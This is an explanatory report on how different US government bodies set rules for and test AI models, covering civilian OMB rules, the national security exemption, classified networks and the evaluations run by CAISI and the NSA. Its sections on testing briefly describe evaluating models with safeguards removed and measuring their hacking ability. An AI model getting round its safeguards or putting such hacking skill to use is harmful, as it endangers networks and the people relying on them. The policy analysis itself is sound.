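# Different AI safety standards across the agencies of one government

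## Which parts of the US government set rules for AI

The US government has no single authority for AI. The White House, the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025), the intelligence agencies and several civilian bodies each write rules for the AI that federal employees buy and use. Regulators oversee what private companies do with AI. The rules for a particular model depend mostly on who uses it, for what job, and on what kind of computer network.

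Suppose a developer sells four customers the same general-purpose model, software that can summarize documents, answer questions and write code. A federal health agency uses it to help decide who qualifies for a benefit. A military command uses it to plan supply routes, and a spy agency uses it to translate intercepted messages. A private company builds it into a product that reads medical scans.

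The health agency must follow the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. If the model's output is a principal basis for deciding claims, the agency is using "high-impact AI" and must either put minimum risk practices in place or stop using the model for this purpose. M-25-21 would probably not apply to the command or the spy agency, because their tools would be part of national security systems. These are government information systems for intelligence, military or related purposes, and US law exempts them from many civilian technology rules. The command follows Pentagon directives instead, and the spy agency follows policies that the Director of National Intelligence oversees. The company follows none of these. Its regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), applies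 medical device law and assesses whether the scan reader is safe and effective, regardless of whose model it uses.

The software is the same in all four cases.

### Who controls what

Two bodies manage how civilian agencies use and buy AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the Executive Office of the President that supervises agencies' spending and management, wrote the memo M-25-21, which sets out what civilian agencies must do before and while they use AI. For example, each agency must have a chief AI officer and keep an inventory of its AI uses. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's bulk buyer, runs contracts that other agencies order from, which gives it control over the terms on which vendors sell.

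The Defense Department has its own chain of authority for AI. The Secretary sets policy for the whole department, and the Chief Digital and AI Office has principal responsibility for developing and deploying AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The AI office writes the guidance, and the military services and defense agencies carry it out. The AI office reported directly to the department's second-in-command until August 2025, when the Pentagon moved it under the official in charge of research and engineering. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026.

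The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the spy agencies and oversees the rules for their information systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own, belongs to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community. Since June 2026, it has also been responsible for judging how useful commercial models would be to hackers. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency was taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing program, though the NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies.

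The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes technical standards but does not enforce them. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, under voluntary agreements with their developers. The center recently changed its name, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows, but its work is much the same. It runs unclassified evaluations focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also leads a joint testing taskforce that began with the Pentagon, the Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

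The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and can give other civilian agencies orders about them. Regulators such as the FDA oversee products and industries, each under its own statutes. OMB's M-25-21 applies when a regulator's own staff use AI in their work, but it does not govern how the agency regulates a company's AI.

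### How binding each instrument is

These bodies act through legal instruments that differ greatly in strength. Statutes are the strongest, because Congress passes them, courts enforce them, and an agency cannot set them aside by memo. The statute that most affects which agency sets rules for AI is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which divides responsibility for government information systems. The Secretary of Defense is responsible for one set, the Director of National Intelligence for another, and the heads of other agencies for the national security systems they run. President Trump used that division to assign tasks in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), his June directive on AI in national security.

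Executive orders and presidential memoranda bind the officials who work for the president, and they last as long as a president wants them to. NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum-25, President Biden's directive on the same subject, less than two years after Biden signed it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, ends with the standard provision that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government in court. An order can command a private company only if a statute gives the president that power.

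An OMB memorandum carries less force. It binds agencies, and OMB addressed M-25-21 even to the independent regulatory ones. But an agency that falls short usually answers to OMB rather than a court, and OMB relies mainly on the agency's own compliance plans, annual inventory, and any other reports it requests.

Department directives apply only to the department's own people. A well-known example is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. In NSPM-11, the White House gave the Secretary 90 days to update it. CISA's Binding Operational Directives are unusual because they apply to civilian agencies across the government. In the June 2 order, the White House told CISA to issue them within 30 days to speed up the defense of civilian systems. For the Pentagon's systems and for national security systems, it gave that responsibility to the Secretary and to the Committee on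 National Security Systems, an interagency body.

Most of these rules bind officials, while vendors are usually bound by their contracts. The newest example is GSA's AI clause. As Will reported in *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), the agency issued it in the fall of 2026 as a "deviation," a departure from the usual procurement regulation that takes effect while formal rulemaking continues, and made it mandatory from October 19. Vendors and civil-liberties groups disliked a requirement that models follow "unbiased AI principles." GSA cut the list of principles, but contractors must still hand over related documentation on request. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told Will that GSA could do only so much because an executive order requires agencies to buy models that follow those principles. GSA had more freedom where no higher rule limited it, and it dropped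 an any-lawful-use license from its March draft, as the law firm Jenner & Block noted in *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*.

The president can also use contracts to apply policy to companies that an order could not directly bind. In NSPM-11, the White House told the heads of national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. A vendor can avoid a contract clause by declining to sell, but it then loses the customer.

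Voluntary agreements are formally the weakest instrument, but the government relies on them heavily to test frontier models. CAISI's 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced in May, are voluntary. So is the framework in the June 2 order, under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider release. The White House added that nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing. The administration chose this approach deliberately. When it announced a further order and an industry accord in September, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

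The program is voluntary, but under the June order the NSA uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model," and it does not need the developer's consent. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, wrote that developers can decline the program but not the label, in a post that appears in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

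### Classified networks and how a model reaches one

The government sorts classified information into three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. A classified network is a government network that is allowed to carry such information and is separate from the public internet. The Pentagon's main network for secret material is SIPRNet, and its unclassified counterpart is NIPRNet.

The Pentagon grades the cloud services it rents by "Impact Level," which reflects how sensitive the data are and how much harm a leak, data corruption or an outage would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's shared computing, sets out four levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

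| Impact Level | What the service may hold | Usual connection for Pentagon staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public data and unclassified data of low sensitivity | Internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information: unclassified data that a law or policy requires agencies to protect | NIPRNet |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet |
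| 6 | Classified information up to secret | SIPRNet |

Level 5 shows that a national security system can be unclassified, so a model running on an unclassified network can still fall outside the civilian rules.

The guide covers classification levels only up to secret. For anything higher, DISA refers readers to other Pentagon policies and to the intelligence community's cloud services. Pentagon announcements nevertheless refer to an Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon now plans to run commercial models on networks at this level, one step above the top of the published scale.

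A lab normally serves its model over the internet from commercial data centers, which SIPRNet users cannot reach, so somebody has to install a copy inside the network. For Level 6, DISA requires the cloud company to run the service on dedicated equipment, separate from the rest of its infrastructure, but expects it to be an exact or close copy of the commercial product. A Pentagon component must sponsor the service. An accredited outside assessor then checks it against the civilian government's cloud-security baseline and a list of extra military controls, and DISA decides whether to grant a provisional authorization. Before a command can use the service, its own authorizing official must also accept the risk for that command's particular data and purpose. Software that runs on an approved cloud inherits the cloud's security controls but also needs its own assessment.

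All of this is security authorization, in which assessors look at things like encryption, staff clearances and intrusion monitoring. This is separate from checking whether a model gives true answers and refuses requests it should refuse, so a model on a very secure server could still do badly at both.

AI labs get their models onto secure government networks in two main ways. Some go through a cloud provider that already has secure facilities. Oracle says it has 10 cloud regions for the US government and its customers, covering everything from Level 2 to top secret and special access programs. Others go through an integrator, a contractor that combines several companies' products into one system and sells it. Breaking Defense reported that Anthropic's model Claude was in use on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit. Under DISA's rules, the company that holds the Pentagon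 contract is responsible for the security compliance of everything beneath it, so in both cases the government may be dealing with a company that didn't train the model.

In May 2026 the Pentagon made its own agreements with eight companies to put AI on classified Level 6 and Level 7 networks "for lawful operational use," according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The eight include developers such as OpenAI and Google and infrastructure companies such as Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Plenty of military AI use doesn't need a classified network, and by then more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform.

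### Rules about testing and rules about use

A testing rule governs who tests a model, how they test it, and who sees the results. A use rule governs what people may do with the model, such as whether a caseworker may rely on it to refuse a benefit. Officials often discuss the two together, but different offices tend to write them.

NSPM-11 assigns the testing of national security AI and the rules for its use to different bodies. The White House gave the Secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods. It gave the Committee on National Security Systems and OMB 90 days to issue a policy on how national security systems may use AI, and asked them to keep it as consistent with the civilian rules as was appropriate. M-25-21, from the Executive Office of the President, makes a similar division. It governs what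 agencies do with AI but expressly excludes the development of test methods and standards for the public or the government as a whole, which is the sort of work NIST and CAISI do.

A test result also doesn't necessarily restrict who can use a model. The NSA labels a model a "covered frontier model" if it is unusually capable at hacking, but the June 2 order doesn't limit which agencies may use such a model. The White House told CISA to help agencies get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and said others should benefit too, including rural hospitals and community banks.

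Testing whether a model does one office's job reliably is different from testing what the model is capable of. A benefits office can be quite sure that a model reads its forms correctly without knowing whether the same model could break into the office's network. The distinction is not always sharp, since OMB encourages agencies to keep testing the AI they buy, including in real-world conditions, and GSA's clause combines a government right to evaluate models with instructions on how they should behave.

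## The national security exemption

The civilian AI rules don't apply to a "national security system," so the definition of that term, more than any other, determines which rules a federal model falls under. Congress wrote the definition with computer security in mind, long before agencies were buying language models.

The definition, in govinfo's *Title 44*, the government's online text of that part of the US Code, covers any information system that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organization runs on its behalf, if the system meets at least one of six tests:

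1. Its function, operation or use involves intelligence activities.
2. It involves cryptologic activities related to national security, such as making and breaking codes.
3. It involves command and control of military forces.
4. It involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system.
5. It is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions.
6. Procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

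The fifth test has an exception for routine administrative and business systems, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. The exception does not apply to the other five tests, so even a cafeteria ordering app would probably count as a national security system under the sixth test if it ran only on a secret network.

None of the tests for a national security system concerns what the system might do to the people it helps make decisions about. *Guideline for Identifying an Information System as a National Security System* (Barker, 2003) traces the definition's wording to the Warner Amendment, which exempted some military computing from civilian purchasing rules, and the Computer Security Act of 1987. Congress re-enacted the definition in 2014 without changing any of the tests, and OMB later applied it to AI.

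Each agency applies the definition to its own systems. To make those decisions consistent, NIST published Barker's guideline, which it developed with the Pentagon and the NSA. The agency head names an information security official, who can use a checklist with one question for each of the six tests. A "yes" to any question makes the system a national security system. Agencies may use another method as long as they follow the statutory definition.

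A system's status can also change while the software stays the same. If the manager of a military or intelligence mission decides that a system has become critical to the mission, it becomes a national security system. It stops being one when the manager decides otherwise or the mission ends. Barker warned agencies not to change a system's status casually, because it may be difficult to meet the changing security requirements if the system moves back and forth. An agency that disagrees with a mission manager can take the dispute to OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems. Barker described no way for a member of the public to challenge an agency's decision.

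### The civilian rulebook

The Executive Office of the President issued M-25-21 in April 2025 to replace a Biden-era memo. Its strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and access to things like housing, credit, jobs and government services. AI can still be high-impact when a person reviews its output, for example if a caseworker signs every denial but relies mainly on the model's score.

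OMB also listed 15 kinds of use that it presumes are high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for the decision. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk that a visa applicant poses, and deciding a federal employee's pay. An official who rebuts the presumption must do so in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

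Seven minimum practices apply to high-impact uses. For example, a health agency that wants a model to help decide benefit claims must first test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If the vendor won't share the code or training data, the agency can query the model and study its answers, or send the vendor test cases to run and report on. The agency must also complete an impact assessment that covers the tool's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone inside the agency who did not work on the tool reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

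The other five practices mostly concern what happens once the tool is running. The agency must monitor the tool for failures and for changes in the model or the setting, train its operators, and provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. When appropriate, people harmed by a decision must be able to get a timely human review and appeal the decision, and users and the public must have a way to give feedback. These qualifiers give agencies a good deal of discretion, and the duty to test before deployment has fewer of them.

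The practices have two exceptions, waivers and pilot programs. A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular application after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must tell OMB within 30 days and must recertify the waiver every year. Pilot programs are exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt out where possible, and the agency still follows the practices where practicable. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to bring every other tool into compliance or stop using it.

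Agencies must also publish their annual AI inventories. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let them group 20 common uses, such as drafting documents and sorting email, and required individual entries for the rest. An entry describes the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs and any vendor. For a deployed high-impact tool, the agency must also answer questions about testing, monitoring, appeals and the other practices. Agencies can withhold sensitive entries from the public version, but not to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment.

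M-25-21 does not cover AI when it is a component of a national security system. The memo also exempts the intelligence agencies from its high-impact rules and its inventory, even for systems that are not national security systems. It exempts the Pentagon only from the inventory.

| Where the AI runs | Minimum practices for high-impact uses | Waiver reports | Public inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency, ordinary system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
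| Pentagon, ordinary system | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intelligence agency, ordinary system | No | No | No |
| Any agency, national security system | No | No | No |

The civilian rules apply to the Pentagon's ordinary systems, and the department must report waivers to OMB as other agencies do. But without an inventory, outsiders have no list of the high-impact tools the rules cover.

### OMB's reason for leaving these systems out

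OMB explained the exclusion in 2024, when it finalized the memo that M-25-21 later replaced. It had received 208 written submissions on its draft. Some commenters thought the definition of a national security system was too broad, and feared that an agency could exempt a police or immigration tool with only a trivial national security purpose. Others asked what would happen to "dual-use" systems, which serve both national security and other purposes. Some wanted OMB to drop the military and intelligence carve-outs entirely.

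OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) rejected these requests mainly on legal grounds. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had excluded AI in national security systems from OMB's guidance and left it to a separate national security memorandum. OMB added that the Advancing American AI Act, one of the statutes behind its memo, gave it no authority over the intelligence agencies and exempted the Pentagon from the inventory. It also said that agencies could not lightly designate a system as a national security system, because the law limits the grounds for doing so and such systems face strict cybersecurity controls.

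President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but OMB kept the exclusion in M-25-21. The limits that OMB cited in the Act are still there, but they protect particular organizations and do not explain why the exclusion should cover, for example, a classified system at a civilian department. The main legal obstacle in 2024 was a president's instruction, which a president can change.

Trump has already given OMB some responsibility for these systems. NSPM-11 gave it a role in writing AI policy for them. A week later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) assigned OMB to oversee civilian agencies' compliance with the cybersecurity rules for their own national security systems, except in any parts of those agencies that belong to the intelligence community.

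### What governs the exempt systems

Biden signed the promised memorandum, NSM-25, in October 2024. Its full title, given in *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, covers US leadership in AI, its use for national security, and its "safety, security, and trustworthiness." A companion framework contained the detailed rules. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, says the framework prohibited some uses, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum risk practices. The prohibited uses included tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, and removing human control from decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

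For about 19 months, the exempt systems had a rulebook with roughly the same structure as the civilian one. On June 5, 2026, Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in one sentence of NSPM-11. That phrase most naturally includes the framework, which the Biden White House had released with NSM-25.

NSPM-11 is in force, but it is mostly a statement of principles and a list of assignments. It requires national security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. "Controllability," for example, means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum also forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. The White House did not attach a new list of high-impact uses or minimum practices, and EPIC criticized that omission. EPIC also objected to a reference to the privacy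 and civil liberties of "American citizens," because constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States.

NSPM-11 left the practical rules to a governance policy, with implementation and reporting requirements, due from OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems by September 3, 2026. A classified annex on sensitive issues was due the same day. Agencies must then update their own policies and review them every year. Because NSPM-11 does not require the governance policy to be published, outsiders can be less sure of what replaced the rules Trump removed, and the absence of a public text would not prove that the committee had missed its deadline.

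The Office of the Director of National Intelligence also published AI ethics principles for the intelligence agencies in 2020 and issued Intelligence Community Directive 505, on artificial intelligence, in early 2025. The White House mentioned neither in NSPM-11. The principles predate NSM-25, so they can hardly be guidance "associated" with it. The directive's status is less clear, because it came a few months after NSM-25. Even if it remained in force after June 2026, the intelligence agencies have to bring it into line with the new memorandum.

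Other rules apply to the same systems for other purposes. ISOO (2026), the National Archives office that oversees the classification system, issued guidance in March on using AI with classified and controlled unclassified information. NSPM-12, which covers cybersecurity, lets the Committee on National Security Systems issue binding directives to every agency with such a system. It also makes NIST's security standards the minimum unless the committee decides otherwise.

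In cybersecurity, the exempt systems must normally match or exceed the civilian standard. For AI governance, the White House asked only for as much consistency with M-25-21 as is "appropriate." An agency might reasonably run a secret translation tool without a public feedback form, but the wording would also allow a policy that dropped independent review or testing if its drafters thought those inappropriate.

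*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, presents two former officials' differing views of the change. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, saw more continuity than change, particularly in the emphasis on commanders' responsibility for AI. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, saw a bigger shift in testing. Under the Biden approach, testing of frontier models went through NIST and was voluntary, while NSPM-11 brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a term of their contracts. Both can be right, since Horowitz was mostly describing who is accountable and Nguyen was describing who does the testing. Neither point addresses EPIC's complaint about the missing list of minimum practices.

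### Three cases near the line

Some agencies do both police and intelligence work, and the law counts only parts of them as members of the intelligence community. These parts are the FBI's intelligence elements and, at the Department of Homeland Security, mainly the Office of Intelligence and Analysis. Suppose an FBI agent in a criminal case uses a face-matching model to identify a robbery suspect. OMB presumes this use is high-impact, so the minimum practices apply. The practices don't apply if an analyst in the bureau's intelligence branch runs the same photograph through the same model, because that branch is part of the intelligence community. They also don't apply if the criminal agent runs the search on a classified system.

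A single system that serves both groups is harder to classify. The statutory test is whether its use "involves" intelligence activities, but the statute does not specify how much involvement is enough. Barker read "intelligence activities" as everything the intelligence agencies are authorized to do under the executive order that governs them, and noted that this can include some counterdrug and counterterrorism work with no foreign link. On that reading, even light intelligence use might exempt the whole system. Commenters raised this dual-use problem in 2024. OMB answered that designation is a serious matter, but did not give agencies a rule for mixed systems.

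A civilian department might test a document-screening model, complete its impact assessment and put it into service under M-25-21. If an office that handles classified files then installs a copy on a secret network, that copy becomes part of a national security system and falls outside the memo's scope, even though the original is still covered.

If the tool had moved to a new civilian setting, the department might have had to assess it again. Under M-25-21, a significant change in a tool's context or purpose counts as a "significant modification," and agencies have to plan for reassessment after one. Moving the tool to national security use makes the old assessment less reliable and also removes the civilian duty to redo it. Another rule may require new testing, but either way the department can't assume that its first assessment is enough. Such moves should become more common, since the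 White House wants national security agencies to adapt commercial AI and to set up exchanges for sharing models across separate networks.

Payroll is the statute's example of a routine business application, so an unclassified system that pays the Pentagon's civilian staff should stay under M-25-21, even though the Pentagon owns it. If the system uses AI to decide someone's pay, OMB presumes the use is high-impact.

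The answer changes if the payroll covers undercover officers and runs entirely on a classified network, because the payroll exception does not apply to the sixth test. It may also change if the employer is an intelligence agency, since M-25-21 exempts those agencies from the high-impact rules whatever system they use.

NSPM-12 defines "national security system" more broadly than OMB does. Its definition also covers Pentagon and intelligence systems that hold information whose exposure or loss would have a debilitating effect on their missions. A complete set of military pay records could well meet that description, so the payroll system might be a national security system for cybersecurity and an ordinary one for AI. NSPM-11 does not define the term, so the reach of the new AI policy depends on which definition its drafters choose. If they choose the broader one and M-25-21 is not changed,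 some Pentagon systems could fall under both sets of AI rules.

NSPM-12 may at least produce a better count. Every agency must keep an inventory of its national security systems, update it annually and make it available to the NSA's director. The White House also ordered a working group to determine which civilian agency systems belong on the list. But even a complete inventory might not show which systems contain AI.

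### How other governments draw the line

The European Union's AI Act exempts uses according to their purpose. Article 2(3) excludes AI that is sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company. According to the Act's explanatory recitals, a system that serves both national security and law enforcement stays within the Act, although a security agency may still use it for its own work. The shared FBI database would probably be covered in Europe, at least for its police functions.

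The Act sets no alternative rules for the uses it exempts. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act treats international law as the better framework for military AI. France and Poland, for example, therefore each decide whether their own intelligence agencies have an AI rulebook.

Britain comes closest to having parallel guidance for military and civil AI. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), which the Ministry of Defence issued in 2024, sets requirements for people who build, buy and use military AI. Civil departments have the *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, from 2025, and a standard for publishing records of their algorithmic tools, which has exemptions for national security. These are all internal policies, so they lack the legal force of the EU Act. JSP 936 does show that a ministry can publish rules for military AI without revealing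 what its systems do.

Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* excludes the defense portfolio and the national intelligence community, though both may adopt parts of it voluntarily. The exclusion lets them write their own rules but doesn't require them to. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, also excludes national security systems. It requires federal departments to assess the impact of automated decisions about the public. Canada's defense department published an AI strategy in 2024, but a strategy sets goals rather than practices that officials must follow before using a tool.

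How much an exemption matters depends partly on how strong the rules are. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. It found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and that none of the jurisdictions outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. Exempting a defense ministry from voluntary guidance changes little. The US exemption matters more because civilian agencies must stop using high-impact tools that don't comply.

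### Whether the exemption is justified

The most obvious argument for the exemption is secrecy. A public list of an intelligence agency's AI systems could help an adversary work out what the agency can collect or how to fool its software. This is a good reason to keep the list secret, but a weaker reason to have no list and a still weaker reason to skip an impact assessment, because officials can classify both. OMB already lets civilian agencies withhold sensitive entries from the public, and under NSPM-12 the NSA's director can see other agencies' inventories of their secret systems.

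Defenders also argue that national security work differs from civilian work. An agency can't invite the target of foreign surveillance to appeal, and a commander in combat can't wait for an independent reviewer to comment on an impact assessment. Two of the seven civilian practices, appeals and public feedback, are indeed poorly suited to national security work. But the case for testing, monitoring, operator training and human oversight seems at least as strong in the military as in a benefits office, and the White House calls for versions of all four in NSPM-11. A waiver process could handle emergencies, although a defender might reply that if commanders needed waivers all the time, the rule would only add paperwork. The difference in missions seems to be a better argument for separate rules, which the 2024 framework provided, than for no rules.

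Critics worry most about self-designation, because the agency that would have to follow the civilian rules also decides whether its system is exempt. OMB's 2024 reply is persuasive only for systems that would otherwise be ordinary. It argued that the designation brings demanding cybersecurity requirements, which few agencies would take on just to avoid an impact assessment. But an office already on a classified network has met those requirements, so it can add another AI tool there and gain the exemption with little extra work.

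The statutory definition was written for computer security rules, which should depend on how much damage a leak or an intrusion would do, and it is a reasonable attempt to identify systems where that damage would be severe. Rules on appeals and civil rights should depend on how a system affects people. These two considerations often differ. A secret logistics model may never affect anyone's rights, while a classified watchlist tool might keep someone off a plane.

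The last argument for the exemption is that the chain of command already makes someone responsible. In NSPM-11, the White House held commanders and agency heads accountable for the lawful use of AI at every level. Horowitz considered this the right principle for military AI, one that experts from both parties have supported for years. But he doubted that people would trust this White House to apply it, because it works only if those in charge respect institutional checks. Nguyen wanted Congress to put the assurance and accountability requirements, and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, into defense and intelligence legislation. A later president could not then rescind them with a memorandum, as Trump did with Biden's.

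## What each agency means by testing a model

Federal officials use "tested" to mean several different things. One may mean that CAISI measured how well a model could help someone break into a computer network. Another may mean that an assessor checked the encryption on the servers that run the model. Both can be right about the same model, and anyone who hears either could easily assume that somebody has also checked whether its answers are correct.

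The agencies' tests differ in who runs them, which version of the model they use and what they measure. Several have no pass mark.

| Test | Who runs it | What they test | What they measure | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI capability evaluation | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | A model, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Dangerous skills, such as hacking | No pass mark; the developer decides what to change |
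| Classified cyber benchmark | NSA decides the result | A model, in no specified version | Hacking ability | A high score brings a label, not a ban |
| Pentagon operational testing | Military testers | The whole system and its users | Whether it does a military job in realistic conditions | Leaders can fix, delay or drop it, or go ahead anyway |
| Intelligence agency testing | Each agency, under common standards | Models an agency may buy | Nine qualities, including performance and safety | The agency decides |
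| NIST evaluation platform | NIST | Models that developers submit | Performance on hidden data | No pass mark; NIST publishes the scores |
| Security authorization | Outside assessors and government officials | The service and network around the model | Protection of data and systems | Without approval, the agency can't use the service |
| Product review | A regulator, such as the FDA | A finished product | Safety and effectiveness for a stated purpose | Without any approval the law requires, the company can't sell it |

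### CAISI's capability evaluations

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, regardless of how a customer plans to use it. For example, an evaluator studying hacking might give a model a program with a known flaw and see whether it finds the flaw and writes code to exploit it. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some were of unreleased advanced models.

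Five labs have agreements with CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier agreements that gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI later renegotiated its existing partnerships to reflect new directions from the commerce secretary. Meta had not signed, and in late June the White House was still urging it to do so, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

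Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are technical measures that make a model refuse requests, or that detect or block harmful use. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the evaluator learns that the refusal worked, but not whether the model could give a correct explanation to someone who got around the refusal.

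CAISI often tests a model that ordinary customers will never use. This makes sense for measuring danger, but the results are a better guide to what the model could do if misused than to how the commercial version will behave at work. For example, they don't measure how often the commercial version refuses legitimate requests, which matters to a military engineer who has to ask about explosives.

NIST has not announced a score that a model must reach or stay below. It described the agreements as supporting information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements." So if CAISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer, and the developer decides what to do. The government also has other powers. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and listed this among the administration's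 "other approaches" to AI.

CAISI can turn to TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency taskforce it leads, for help with subjects outside its own expertise. NIST announced the taskforce in November 2024, with founding members that included 10 of the Energy Department's national laboratories. It covers nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, as well as CAISI's usual subjects. Its members develop test methods together and can take part in CAISI's evaluations, and the May agreements allow some of that testing in classified environments. Their help is especially useful for nuclear weapons, because few people outside the laboratories could judge whether an answer was dangerous. A Pentagon expert's participation in an evaluation does not mean that the Pentagon has approved the model for its own use.

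Even a simple capability score can be hard to interpret. In guidance that CAISI helped write, NIST warned that common ways of reporting benchmark results can confuse different notions of performance and misstate the uncertainty. For example, a model that gets 90% of a fixed set of questions right won't necessarily get 90% of similar new ones right.

CAISI's independence and capacity are also in doubt. Its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Both facts make it harder for another agency to rely on CAISI's future measurements, though they don't make its earlier ones wrong.

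### The classified cyber benchmark

Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, 2026, set up a second test of hacking ability and put different officials in charge of it. Summaries of the order disagree about these officials' roles, but its text is fairly clear.

Three officials are jointly responsible for building the classified benchmark and setting the threshold: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the NSA's director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through CISA's director. They must consult several others, including the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. The NSA's director then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model." The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and CISA's director, but does not need their agreement. The Congressional Research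 Service's list of officials responsible for the benchmark left out the Treasury and included some who have only an advisory role. NIST, CAISI's parent, is consulted on the benchmark but has no named role in deciding which models are covered.

Crossing the threshold means that a model is unusually good at hacking, not that it has passed or failed. That skill is useful for both defending and attacking networks. The developer can then join a voluntary process, giving the government access to the model for up to 30 days and working with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will also get it early. These partners might include power companies or banks. The 30 days come before the partners get the model, so the public release could be later still. A developer can also ask for a determination while a model is under development.

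The NSA can benchmark a model without the developer's consent, but in practice it would probably need the developer's help to test an unreleased one. It could test a released model by buying access like anyone else. If the developer refuses to cooperate, the benchmark may come too late to give defenders a head start.

In the order, the White House did not specify which version of a model the NSA should test. The agency's deputy director has said the agency wants access to all models on the market, but DiMolfetta noted that "access" could mean several things. The NSA could use a service the company controls, run a copy in a government environment, or receive a model for security testing of classified networks. These kinds of access might produce different scores, because a commercial service that blocks hacking requests could make a model look weaker than it is.

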